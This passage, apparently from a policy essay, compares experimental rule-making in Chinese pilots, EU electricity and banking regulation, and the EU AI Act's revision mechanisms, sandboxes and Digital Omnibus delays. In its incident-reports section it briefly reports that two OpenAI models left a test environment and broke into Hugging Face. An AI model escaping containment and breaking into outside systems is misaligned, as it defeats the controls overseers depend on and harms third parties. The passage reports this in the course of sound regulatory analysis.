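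Randomly chosen officials may still try too hard because they know that Beijing is watching. The ministry could limit each city to the budget it would have after national adoption, and take injury figures from hospitals or insurers instead of city hall. It could also reward mayors for complete data whatever the result, but they might then be less willing to work on the pilot. Wang and Yang see no easy way around this, because the ambition that biases China's experiments also motivates local governments to carry them out.

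### When the product is online everywhere

A courier rule suits this design because deliveries happen in a particular city. A chatbot rule is much harder to confine to one place. If Shenzhen alone required a chatbot to refuse certain requests, the developer might change the model for all of China to avoid running two versions. The comparison cities would then get the changed model too. If the developer ran two versions, people in Shenzhen could get around the rule by hiding their location or using another service.

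This leakage makes a rule look weaker than it is. If a rule reduces a harm by 20% among the people it reaches, but reaches only 80% of users in the pilot city and spreads to 30% of users elsewhere, officials will measure a difference of just 10 percentage points (20% × (0.8 − 0.3)). Harm also crosses city boundaries. Someone in Chengdu can use a chatbot to defraud a pensioner in Shenzhen, so Shenzhen's rule might work perfectly on local users and barely change the number of local victims. And if a developer has published a model's weights, people anywhere can run it on their own computers.

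For many online harms, randomising accounts would make more sense than randomising cities. A provider could introduce a new warning or usage limit for a random half of its users, much as companies already test new features, while the regulator chose in advance which outcomes to measure and checked the data. This would work fairly well for harms to users themselves. It would not help much with fraud, whose victims may never have used the chatbot, or with a dangerous capability that a single user could exploit.

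Local pilots are more useful for regulating AI used in specific places. Cities could, for example, try different ways of inspecting diagnostic software in hospitals or investigating complaints about algorithms that set work schedules. They could do this under a national rule already in force, so nobody would have to wait for protection while officials worked out how best to enforce it.

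## How European regimes revise their rules through experience

China's central government decides where to run a pilot and what its results mean. The European Commission rarely has that much power and depends on the governments and regulators of 27 countries, which know more about local conditions. When the Commission began opening national markets such as electricity to competition in the 1990s, neither it nor the national governments knew what the common rules should be.

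Sabel and Zeitlin (2007), in *Learning from Difference*, argue that European officials responded with a distinctive way of making rules, which they call experimentalist governance. EU institutions and member states agree on a broad goal and on ways to measure progress towards it. National authorities then pursue the goal in whatever way they think best. In return for this freedom, they report regularly on their results, which peers in other countries compare with the results of different methods. The participants use what they learn to revise the methods, the measurements and sometimes the goal itself, then repeat the process. A 2000 water law, for example, required "good" water status by 2015 but left officials to work out much of what "good" meant as they went along.

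This approach is looser than an experimental rule in Gubler's sense. Nobody assigns countries to different methods, so a country may do better because its administration is more capable, not because its method is better. The rules also don't have to expire.

### The penalty default

Sabel and Zeitlin acknowledge that peer review is weak by itself. A country can ignore its peers' recommendations, take part only for show, or report misleading figures. Their main remedy is the penalty default, a fallback so unattractive that even reluctant parties would rather cooperate.

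The idea comes from contract law. In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner pointed out that courts can sometimes do better by filling a gap in a contract with a rule that most people would not have chosen. Suppose a factory orders a spare part and will have to close if the part arrives late. If the seller has to pay for every consequence of a delay, the factory has no reason to mention that risk. But if the seller has to pay only for foreseeable losses, the factory must either reveal its unusual risk or bear the loss itself. Once the seller knows, the two can agree on a price for faster delivery.

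In electricity, the Commission periodically threatened to use competition law against companies that obstructed an agreement. Companies had good reason to fear this, because competition law deals with one case at a time and only after the event, so it could never have produced a workable system for sharing power lines. Sabel and Zeitlin distinguish this kind of threat from the "shadow of hierarchy", in which officials could take over the task and do it tolerably well. The two kinds of threat often work together in practice, according to ECPR's *Author-meets-Critics* (2024), a summary of Bernardo Rangoni's book on five EU sectors.

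Either kind of threat has to be credible. Suppose a company would lose nothing under the status quo, 10 under a compromise and 100 under the fallback. It will accept the compromise only if it thinks refusing carries more than a 10% chance of the fallback. A regulator may hesitate to impose a rule it knows would work badly, and the companies know this.

### How electricity rules changed

*Is experimentalist governance self-limiting or self-reinforcing?* (Rangoni and Zeitlin, 2021) follows EU electricity regulation over more than twenty years, using official documents and 25 interviews. One of the main problems was deciding who could use the power lines between countries, which had limited capacity. The EU's first electricity directive, in 1996, required access without discrimination but did not specify how to provide it. From 1998 the Commission brought regulators, grid operators, electricity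 companies, traders and consumers together twice a year in an informal body called the Florence Forum.

At that time, operators mostly shared out capacity by order of application, in proportion to requests or through long-term contracts. These methods favoured established companies, and Germany, France and Italy were reluctant to abandon them. But auctions were starting at the French-Spanish border. After comparing the alternatives in 2000, the Forum agreed that auctions should replace the old methods. A 2003 regulation made auctions compulsory and required the Commission to report on the experience within three years.

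The next disagreement was about what kind of auction to use. In an explicit auction, traders buy space on the line separately from the electricity, so they have to guess what prices will be on each side of the border. An implicit auction sells the two together. The Commission preferred implicit auctions in principle but doubted that they were feasible. Spain and the Nordic countries could use them because each market had a single electricity exchange, but exchanges elsewhere feared that a single European one would put them out of business. Regulators therefore organised voluntary regional trials. France, Belgium and the Netherlands linked their markets through implicit auctions, and by 2007 most regions were planning to adopt them and the electricity industry's association had publicly changed its mind.

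Officials then had to link the regions. Under "volume coupling", a joint calculation determines how much electricity crosses each border, and national exchanges set their own prices. Under "price coupling", a single algorithm determines both the flows and the prices. Germany favoured volume coupling, and a German-Danish project tried it. The system twice failed to launch and then produced economically incoherent results. An expert group chose price coupling in 2009. The EU's energy regulation agency, ACER, estimates that price coupling is worth about €1 billion a year, though ACER helps to run the system it is assessing.

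| Problem | Experience that influenced the choice | Agreement | Binding EU rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to share out capacity | Auctions at the French-Spanish border | 2000 | 2003 |
| Which kind of auction to use | Implicit auctions in France, Belgium and the Netherlands | 2007 | 2015 |
| How to link regional auctions | Failure of volume coupling between Germany and Denmark | 2009 | 2015 |

Legislation was slow, with seven years between the 1996 directive and the 2003 regulation and another twelve before the 2015 regulation. Agreement came sooner, and several regions were using implicit auctions years before the law required them. Measuring the response time up to when a duty became enforceable therefore overstates how long the old methods lasted.

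Revision has since become faster because much of it no longer requires legislation. The 2015 regulation told grid operators and exchanges to propose detailed methods for regulators to approve. One of these determines how much capacity is available for next-day trading in a region that ACER says covers 13 countries. ACER set this method in 2019 and operators first used it in June 2022, Mondo Visione (2026) reports. ACER's *Decision 10 2026 on the Fourth amendment to the Core DA CCM* (2026) amended it for the fourth time in July 2026, an average of about one amendment every two years. Exchange operators also proposed new rules for the price-coupling algorithm that month, according to VERT's *ACER to decide on changes to the methodology* (2026), a notice from Lithuania's energy regulator.

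### Whether experimentation fades

Burkhard Eberlein, a political scientist who studied the early Florence Forum, expected experimentation to become less important with time, though not to disappear, since new problems would arise. Experimentation is most useful when nobody knows what to do. Once regulators find a solution that works, companies can calculate what they would gain or lose from any change, and cooperation turns into a fight over money. Governments then return to fixed rules and ordinary enforcement.

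His evidence came mainly from the payments that grid operators receive for carrying electricity between other countries. Talks in the Forum produced an agreement on these payments, but the Commission had to propose legislation to end a deadlock. Rangoni and Zeitlin reply that the resulting law required further monitoring, which suggests that nobody thought the solution was final. In its 2013 review, ACER recommended a new system. The Commission had not acted on this by the time Rangoni and Zeitlin wrote their study, which they explain by noting that the payments come to only about €200 million a year and that the existing system works reasonably well.

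That explanation is plausible, but the same facts could support Eberlein. If peer review had no consequences, one would also expect a review to recommend a change that is never made. Review clauses are weak evidence anyway, because legislators can add them to a law without intending to change it.

The history of cross-border auctions is more persuasive. Each solution raised a narrower problem, and officials compared experience again instead of defending the existing solution. Between 2015 and 2017, regulators and operators created permanent committees to monitor the detailed rules for the whole sector. Rangoni and Zeitlin conclude that experimentation had become self-reinforcing, but when they wrote, nobody had yet amended any of the network codes these committees oversee. ACER's recent amendments are better evidence that revision has become routine.

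These amendments also show that hierarchy remained in place. National regulators could not agree on the latest change to the capacity method, so they had to refer it to ACER, which can make a binding decision. This fallback is closer to the shadow of hierarchy than to a penalty default, because ACER can write a workable method itself. The later evidence fits well with Rangoni (2017), which found a cyclical pattern in energy policymaking rather than a steady decline in experimentation.

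### Telecommunications and banking

Sabel and Zeitlin described these systems as their designers intended them to work, and did not try to assess their effectiveness. Later research has found that very similar institutions can work differently. The EU's 2002 telecommunications framework looks like another experimentalist system on paper. National regulators had to send draft measures that could affect the single market to the Commission and to each other, and take account of the comments. The Commission could make them withdraw a measure.

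In *Uncertainty and Hierarchy in the EU Multi-Level Administrative System*, Rangoni and Mathieu find that the Commission steered telecommunications from above, but in electricity it stayed in the background and let regulators and companies work out the rules. They attribute the difference to policymakers' greater uncertainty about which solutions would work in electricity. In *Balancing experimentalist and hierarchical governance in European Union electricity and telecommunications regulation*, Mathieu and Rangoni (2019) add a political factor, the pattern of preferences among those involved. Officials who believe they know the answer and have strong allies gain little from comparing alternatives.

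An international poverty programme had this problem in an extreme form. Rangoni and Zeitlin cite research showing that its central officials, already convinced they knew the solution, took little interest in reports from individual countries. The countries knew this and took part only as a formality.

Banking combines uncertainty with high interdependence between countries. A bank failure can spread across borders, and banks can move business to wherever supervision is weakest, so letting each country try its own rules would be dangerous. Zeitlin and Rangoni (2022), in *EU regulation between uniformity, differentiation, and experimentalism*, find that European supervisors solve this by applying the same rules to everyone at any given time and revising them often. Electricity regulation has moved in the same direction, though it still leaves national authorities some discretion.

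Since 2014, the European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised the eurozone's largest banks through joint teams of its own staff and national officials, who also inspect banks on site. The teams compare banks across countries and review each one every year, and the ECB can then order a bank to hold more capital. Supervisors can propose changing a method that doesn't suit a particular bank, and the ECB treats its manuals as "living documents". When Zeitlin and Rangoni wrote, national representatives held 21 of the 27 votes on the supervisory board, and the ECB had never used its power to take over the supervision of smaller banks from national authorities.

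Zeitlin and Rangoni suggest that countries may accept uniform rules because they can help to change them. This seems likely, but they judge success by whether countries agree, integrate more deeply, apply the rules and accept them. They do not estimate how many bank failures the system prevented, and regular revisions that satisfy everyone may not make anyone safer.

### When officials can learn from companies

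The comparisons in these cases usually come from countries, but sometimes a company has the local knowledge. *Competition Policy in Action* (Monti and Rangoni, 2022) compares three kinds of competition case in technology markets, all under the same legal powers. In one, manufacturers of television and computer screens had fixed prices for almost a decade. The Commission considered this a textbook cartel and used a solution it had developed in the 1990s. It had little reason to experiment because there was very little to learn.

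The authorities were less certain about hotel-booking websites, which forbade hotels to offer rooms more cheaply elsewhere. The Italian, French and Swedish authorities let the websites stop hotels from charging less on the hotels' own sites, but not from offering different prices on competing booking sites. Germany's authority prohibited both restrictions. In 2016 the Commission and ten national authorities compared the effects of these rules, but they could not tell from the results which rule was better, and the authorities kept to their original positions. Most then asked the Commission for more guidance because companies wanted legal certainty.

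In its first case against Google, over how the company displayed its own specialised search services, the Commission let Google propose the remedy. Google made three rounds of proposals between 2010 and 2014, and its competitors tested them and objected. In 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion but still let it choose how to end the abuse. Google had to report on its remedy every four months for five years, and technical experts and competitors helped check it. By 2020, competitors were complaining that the remedy had failed.

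The Commission may have been right that Google knew its own search engine best, but a company with better information also has a reason to choose the weakest remedy that officials will accept. Competitors were a useful check because they lost business if the remedy was poor, and they could go to court.

### Speed and accountability

Critics usually complain that experimentalist governance is slow and gives too much power to experts. Electricity's seven- and twelve-year intervals support the first complaint, but these were the intervals between pieces of legislation. Regulators can work faster if they have the power to change detailed methods themselves. *EU competition policy* gives another example, the "temporary" frameworks that relax limits on government aid to companies in a crisis. The Commission replaced these in quick succession, which the paper interprets as an experimentalist system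 becoming permanent. The frameworks could equally be an exception that governments found too convenient to give up, as critics of policy experiments would expect.

Accountability is a harder problem. Elected legislators normally set a goal, delegate the work and check whether officials did as instructed. This check doesn't work well if nobody can state the goal precisely in advance. Sabel and Zeitlin propose "dynamic accountability", under which officials must explain their choices to people who know enough to judge them. Citizens can also use comparisons with other countries to challenge their own government, though most are unlikely to read one about a subject like electricity auctions. Sabel and Zeitlin do not claim that the result will automatically be democratic.

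Experts can also become too close to the companies they regulate. The EU created its joint banking teams partly to break up "cozy relationships" between banks and their national supervisors. Including officials from elsewhere reduces that risk, but it doesn't help much if the whole profession shares the industry's assumptions. Even Bernardo Rangoni, who has written much of this research, warns against treating experimentalism as a panacea and lists technocracy, imbalances of power and capture among its risks (University of York, *A new encyclopedia entry by Bernardo Rangoni*, 2026).

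### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Uncertainty about solutions is high for frontier AI because there is no agreed method for showing that a new model is safe. But not every harm involves this uncertainty. A ban on generating sexual images of children needs no period of experimentation, and neither did the response to the screen cartel.

Interdependence is also high, since people in many countries use the same few models. As in banking, this favours rules that are uniform at any given time but change often. It also makes places hard to compare, which is a problem for local pilots of chatbot rules too. Comparing developers is more useful, because they test models and respond to misuse in different ways.

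However, there are few developers to compare. Suppose five equally safe companies each average two serious incidents a year. In about one year out of four, at least one company will have no incidents and another will have four or more, just by chance. An official who told everyone to copy the company with no incidents would be mistaking luck for safer practice. Electricity regulators also had only a few trials, but the German-Danish system failed so obviously that one was enough. Comparing AI developers could likewise reveal clear failures, such as a safeguard that outside testers break within hours, but it would be much less reliable for rare accidents.

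Much of the relevant evidence is private, as METR's assessment of Anthropic showed. Banking is a better model for this than the Florence Forum, because supervisors can inspect a bank and compare confidential data without publishing it. AI regulators would need similar legal powers, and developers would have to report the same measurements in the same way. Competitors could help check a developer's claims, as they did with Google. But Google's competitors wanted a strict rule, and AI companies may all prefer weak ones.

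A penalty default could help bring out this private evidence. For example, a capability trigger could block a model's release until its developer showed that it had adequate safeguards. Developers usually know more about their models than anyone else, and the block would give them a reason to disclose what they know, as with the factory waiting for its spare part. The threat would be credible only if the government were willing to block a product from one of its most valuable companies, perhaps while a foreign competitor released a similar one. An automatic prohibition would be more credible than one that required a new political decision each time.

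The most serious mismatch is speed. EU electricity law requires a report on congestion and the boundaries of trading zones every three years, long enough for about eight doublings at METR's pace. The annual review of a large bank would cover nearly three doublings, and Google's reports, made every four months, would cover about one. Frequent reports are of limited use if revision is slow, and the Google case took about seven years to reach a decision. The AI Act includes scheduled reviews, but these alone are unlikely to keep up with frontier AI.

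An important event could instead trigger a review. Under 2019 guidance for electricity network codes, ACER can assess proposed changes when monitoring reveals a need, without waiting for a fixed date. An AI regulator could similarly start a review after a serious incident or when a developer trains a much more capable model. It would also need the power to change testing requirements without new legislation, as ACER can change its capacity method.

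Even a fast cycle depends on failures that people can survive and correct. Regulators learned a great deal from the German-Danish project, and the losses were acceptable because they could abandon it and choose another system. Where a single failure could cause mass casualties, regulators would have to learn from tests and near misses, which they could do only if developers had to report them.

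## The EU AI Act as a comprehensive law with built-in revision

When European officials drafted the AI Act, they had decades of experience with rules they expected to revise, and they wrote several means of revision into the law. This makes the Act a good test of whether a comprehensive framework can keep up with frontier AI.

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by how people use them. It bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring. Systems used in sensitive areas like hiring, education, credit and border control count as "high-risk", as do AI components that protect safety in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Companies that supply high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep technical records and make sure a person can oversee the system. The Act also sets transparency duties for chatbots and synthetic media, and it places almost no duties on most other uses.

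The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Developers must document their models and have a policy for respecting copyright. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most high-risk systems. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, counts 113 articles in the Act, of which 44 cover high-risk systems and only one deals directly with banned practices.

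### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal judged a system by its intended purpose, but a language model can serve many purposes, from writing poems to ranking job applicants. National governments noticed this before ChatGPT appeared. In November 2021, the country chairing their negotiations suggested leaving general-purpose systems largely outside the Act. By 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, governments had agreed instead to apply some of the high-risk duties to these systems.

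The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed specific duties for developers of large models. That November, France, Germany and Italy objected, preferring codes of conduct to binding rules. In December 2023, just over a year after ChatGPT's release, negotiators agreed on the current two levels of duties.

The Act was still a draft when legislators added the new chapter in response to ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had appeared a year after the Act's adoption, the Commission could not have added the chapter on its own. Under the EU treaties, legislators can let the Commission change only the "non-essential" parts of a law. It could have added a new use to the high-risk list, but a new category with its own duties would have required legislation. ChatGPT was also unusually visible, with millions of users within weeks. Legislators might have missed a dangerous capability that only a few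 specialists knew about.

### The Act's tools for revision

The finished Act contains six main ways of learning from experience.

| Tool | Who acts | How long it takes | Results by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated acts | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Three to six months for objections, after drafting and consultation | The 2026 amendments left the systemic-risk threshold unchanged |
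| Code of Practice | The AI Office, independent experts, developers and civil society | About nine months for the first code | A three-chapter code, published in July 2025 |
| Technical standards | CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies | More than three years | Too late for the original high-risk deadline |
| Sandboxes | National authorities and, if it chooses, the AI Office | Due by August 2027, a year later than planned | Spain's pilot and the guidance from it |
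| Incident reports | Developers, then the AI Office | Two to 15 days for a first report under the Code | Commission questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Periodic review | The Commission | Yearly for the lists of bans and high-risk uses, every four years for the whole Act | First full review due in August 2029 |

A delegated act is a rule that the Commission makes under powers in an existing law. The most important one for frontier AI would change the threshold for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed would perform that many operations in about a month. The threshold serves as a capability trigger, though it measures the size of the training run rather than what the model can do.

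The Act provides two ways to correct a model's classification without changing the numerical threshold that triggers it. A developer can argue that its model isn't dangerous despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, including after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. These corrections apply to one model at a time, so they depend on someone noticing each misclassified model.

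It's less obvious which way the number itself should move. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language performance halved about every eight months. If that continued, a developer in December 2026 could match a 10²⁵ model from August 2024, when the Act entered into force, with

10²⁵ / 2^(28/8) ≈ 9 × 10²³ operations

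This is less than a tenth of the threshold. The threshold should fall over time if the worry is a fixed level of ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, but it should rise as companies train larger models if the aim is to supervise only the most capable ones. The Commission would have to choose between these aims before it could sensibly change the number.

Procedure wouldn't be the main obstacle to revising the threshold. Six months for objections is about 1.4 doublings at METR's pace, far fewer than passed while legislators wrote the Act. In 2025, Crum described the threshold as set "for now". The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, kept the Commission's power to revise the threshold but left the threshold itself unchanged.

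### A fast code and slow standards

The Act's duties for model developers are very general, so the AI Office organised the drafting of a Code of Practice to explain how to meet them. Nearly a thousand participants joined in September 2024, and independent experts led the work. The experts published the final code in July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Its safety chapter asks developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

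Most leading American developers signed the Code, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets the Act's duties. The Code also leaves signatories considerable freedom to decide how much risk is acceptable. Each company can therefore fit its methods to its own models, but this makes the companies harder to compare.

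The legal status of codes weakened in 2026, when the amending regulation removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and make it valid throughout the EU. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and developers can rely on a code it finds adequate. If it finds a code inadequate, it can still write common rules. This fallback gives developers a reason to keep the Code credible, much as ACER's power to decide does in electricity.

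Standards for high-risk systems have been much slower. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards in ten areas by April 2025. In July 2026, about nine doublings after the request, legislators were still citing the missing standards as a reason for delay.

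The Code was easier to write than the standards because it covers a small number of developers and one supervisor led the process. The standards have to work for products as different as hiring software and lifts, and national standards bodies have to agree on the text. The comparison suggests that regulators can write detailed guidance for frontier models quickly because so few companies make them, but it doesn't show that the EU could have written all its standards in nine months.

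Standards can also be set too early. A later version of *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) warns that a standard with overly specific measurements could lock in methods before anyone knows which ones work. It recommends a stable common core with details that can vary by use. This would make standards easier to revise, though a company that wants to know exactly which test to pass would probably find it frustrating.

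### What the sandboxes have produced

The Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. Spain started before the Act was final. It announced a pilot with the Commission in June 2022, set the terms by decree in November 2023, and in 2025 chose twelve high-risk systems from areas such as employment, biometrics and critical infrastructure. With advice from officials, the participating companies tried to meet the Act's requirements before they became binding. In December 2025 Spain's AI agency published sixteen guides for other companies.

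This pilot came closer to Gubler's idea of an experimental rule than most sandboxes do. The decree limited it to 36 months, and officials were trying out the Act's duties instead of exempting a product from them. But with twelve volunteers and no comparison group, the pilot could show only whether companies were able to comply, not whether, say, a hiring tool discriminates less when its maker keeps the required records. It also took three and a half years from announcement to guides, which is tolerable for record-keeping rules but too slow for guidance on a new model.

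Other countries have been slow to prepare. Legislators postponed the original 2 August 2026 deadline for national sandboxes by a year. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact for enforcement, which they were due to do seven months earlier, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

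In a 2025 article, *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, law professor Deirdre Ahern identified three problems for the national sandboxes, including capacity and coordination. Capacity is a problem because an authority may have to advise on a medical system one month and a credit-scoring system the next. Coordination is a problem because a single project can involve the AI regulator, the data protection authority and a sectoral regulator, and because sandboxes in 27 countries could easily interpret the same duty differently.

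The third problem Ahern identifies is attracting companies to sandboxes. Participants who follow the agreed plan and officials' guidance in good faith avoid fines under the Act, but they remain liable for any damage they cause. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues report that companies also fear penalties under other laws, such as medical device law. If sandboxes attract only firms that are confident of complying, officials will learn little about difficult cases.

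The 2026 amendments address part of the coordination problem. They require authorities to cooperate more closely and the Commission to also cover the governance of sandboxes in its common rules. They also allow the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox for certain systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. That could make sandboxes more relevant to frontier AI than Spain's pilot, which dealt with particular applications. However, small and medium-sized companies, which rarely train the most capable models, get priority access.

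### Incident reports and scheduled reviews

Developers of models with systemic risk have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't punish a failure to report until August 2026. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Yicai, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Lawyers might dispute whether the reporting duty covers incidents during testing, which is a good reason to define the duty more clearly.

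The AI Office became more active once it had enforcement powers. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to model developers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models.

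By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter calling for the EU to be able to verify such answers, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it can't check everything.

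The scheduled reviews are much slower. The Commission must consider the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year. It must evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that, or about once every eleven doublings. But the Commission can propose an amendment at any time, and it proposed the first one in November 2025, almost four years before the full review was due.

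### From test results to changed rules

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues think the Act's tools are missing a connection. They divide the system into three levels. Companies at the bottom test their products, the Commission at the top changes the rules, and regulators, standards bodies and inspectors in between pass instructions down and evidence up.

Evidence can reach regulators through a company's own assessment, a sandbox, or an inspection by an independent certification body. The Act involves many organisations in this process but has no clear technical basis for combining their findings. It requires written documentation but doesn't prescribe a machine-readable format, and different tools may measure the same legal requirement in different ways.

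Suppose a hiring tool assesses 100 men, 50 of them qualified, and 100 women, 25 of them qualified, and selects exactly the qualified people. One country's sandbox compares the shares of all men and all women selected and finds that men are twice as likely to be chosen. Another country's sandbox compares the shares of qualified men and qualified women selected and finds no difference, since both are 100%. If each reports only "passed" or "failed" on fairness, the Commission will receive contradictory results about the same tool and may conclude that one country's companies are worse.

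The paper's solution is a technical sandbox, a common testing environment with agreed definitions and machine-readable results. Regulators could use it inside or outside a legal sandbox and look for patterns across thousands of tests. The middle level could then revise guidance without waiting for the four-year review.

This is a sensible proposal, but the paper does not show that better data would change the rules. Politicians may ignore clear evidence, and companies with more staff may dominate the committees that choose the measurements, a danger the paper acknowledges. The missing connection is also less serious for general-purpose models. The AI Office supervises them directly, organises the Code and is part of the Commission, so a worrying test result can reach rule-makers much more directly.

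### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a broader campaign to simplify EU law. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied.

| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
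| National sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI for sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement of general-purpose model duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The regulation's recitals, which give the official reasons for a law, attribute the delay in the high-risk rules to late standards and guidance and to member states that had not set up their authorities. They also state that keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification. The four months for marking content are meant to give companies time to adapt without disrupting the market.

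Supporters see this as the kind of correction a revisable law should allow. Marilena Raouna, speaking for Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, called the deal evidence of the institutions' "ability to act swiftly", as reported in CoinGeek's *EU lawmakers agree provisional deal on simplified AI rules*. Some of the changes respond to experience. For example, makers of machinery faced overlapping requirements, so legislators took a step from horizontal towards vertical regulation by moving machinery to its own sectoral law. They told the Commission to add equivalent AI safety requirements to that law by August 2028.

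The less flattering reading is that the EU failed to deliver what its own law required. Officials had learned that their own preparations were late, but they had no evidence about whether the main high-risk duties reduced harm or cost too much, because those duties had not yet applied to anyone. A government should postpone a duty that nobody can check, but the delay is very weak evidence about whether the duty is a good one.

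The delay also has a lasting effect, because the high-risk duties don't cover a system already on the market when they start to apply, unless its maker later changes its design significantly or a public authority uses it. A company can launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same version without meeting the requirements. The sixteen-month delay allows many more systems to qualify for this exemption, although frequent updates may end it for most of them.

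Legislators also dropped a more flexible timetable. The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk duties a set time after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the new dates in the table. Parliament wanted fixed dates for predictability, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports. The Commission's proposal might have started some duties sooner, but it would also have given companies on the standards committees a reason to work slowly.

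Both readings are partly right, but the strongest evidence for the Act's adaptability is the new ban. Legislators added it to the Commission's proposal after people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexual images of real people around the start of 2026, and it began to apply about eleven months later. The ban covers systems made to produce such images and systems that foreseeably do so without adequate safeguards. However, "undressing" apps had existed since at least 2019, and measured from then, the response took about seven years.

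Eleven months is much less than the 39 months assumed earlier for a change to a comprehensive law. At 39 months, such a law had to cover about 90% of new risks in advance to match the 7.6-month average of a narrow regime. With eleven months, the required share *s* comes from

4*s* + 11(1 − *s*) = 7.6

and is only about 49%. This case was easier than most, though. The ban had very wide support, and legislators could attach it to an amendment that they already had to finish by August. A disputed rule with no such deadline would probably take longer.

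### Delays in Colorado and South Korea

Other broad AI laws have also started late or cautiously. Colorado passed a law in May 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators couldn't agree on how to change its substance, so they postponed it to 30 June 2026. Colorado's law is narrower than the EU's, but it also applies one set of duties across many sectors.

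South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on schedule in January 2026. However, the government announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year, so South Korean companies initially had legal duties but little risk of a penalty. South Korea was also late if response time is measured to the date when officials are first willing to enforce a rule.

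Three cases are too few to prove that comprehensive laws are always delayed, and the reasons differed. Colorado's legislators disagreed about the substance, while Europe's standards were late. But a broad law needs more parts to be ready at once. If each of ten standards had a 90% chance of being on time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten would be on time would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Legislators can reduce this problem by starting each duty when its own standard is ready. China achieves this to some extent by issuing narrow rules separately.

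The safety duties in South Korea's law apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The government set that number by decree, which is useful because officials can revise it without asking the legislature to amend the law. China's 90% test and the EU's delegated acts also let officials revise a threshold this way.

### Open-ended or rigid?

Crum considers the AI Act "incremental and open-ended" despite its breadth. It sets few substantive standards and mostly creates procedures for deciding them later. Fines are likely only after a long exchange between regulators and companies. The Act also combines two competing strategies, regulating applications mostly through national authorities and regulating models from Brussels. Crum thinks one may come to dominate, and compares the arrangement to Sabel and Zeitlin's experimentalist governance.

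Later events support part of this. The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many systems that a company builds on its own model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. This moves the EU closer to the central strategy, since one office can now examine a model and the chatbot built on it together. National officials have also begun to compare their experience. Uuk describes a November 2026 meeting where they discussed sandboxes, market surveillance and banned practices.

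Others argue that the Act's structure makes it hard to adapt. Its rules for high-risk systems come from product safety law, which works best when a manufacturer finishes a product, declares its purpose and has it checked before sale. But AI systems change after release, and customers use them for purposes the developer never intended. Every important change in regulatory method also has to go through standards bodies, 27 sets of national authorities or the legislature.

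Crum's argument relies mainly on the text of the Act, written before the AI Office could enforce it. An open-ended text permits learning but doesn't require anyone to compare results. For high-risk systems, few results will be available before 2028, and the critics have the stronger case so far. For general-purpose models, Crum's description fits fairly well, because a single supervisor can question developers, ask for changes to the Code and adjust the threshold.

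Even that part of the Act can't expand indefinitely. If the exclusion for internal models turned out to cover an unreleased model that helps design its successor, the Commission would have to propose new legislation to close the gap. The Omnibus took a little over eight months, or about two doublings, even with strong pressure to finish.

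## How regulators gain technical expertise

The EU's AI Office can now demand answers from developers, but its officials also need the expertise to tell when an answer is wrong. That expertise is easier to check in four parts: technical staff, access to models and internal data, the ability to run tests, and knowledge that the office keeps when people leave.

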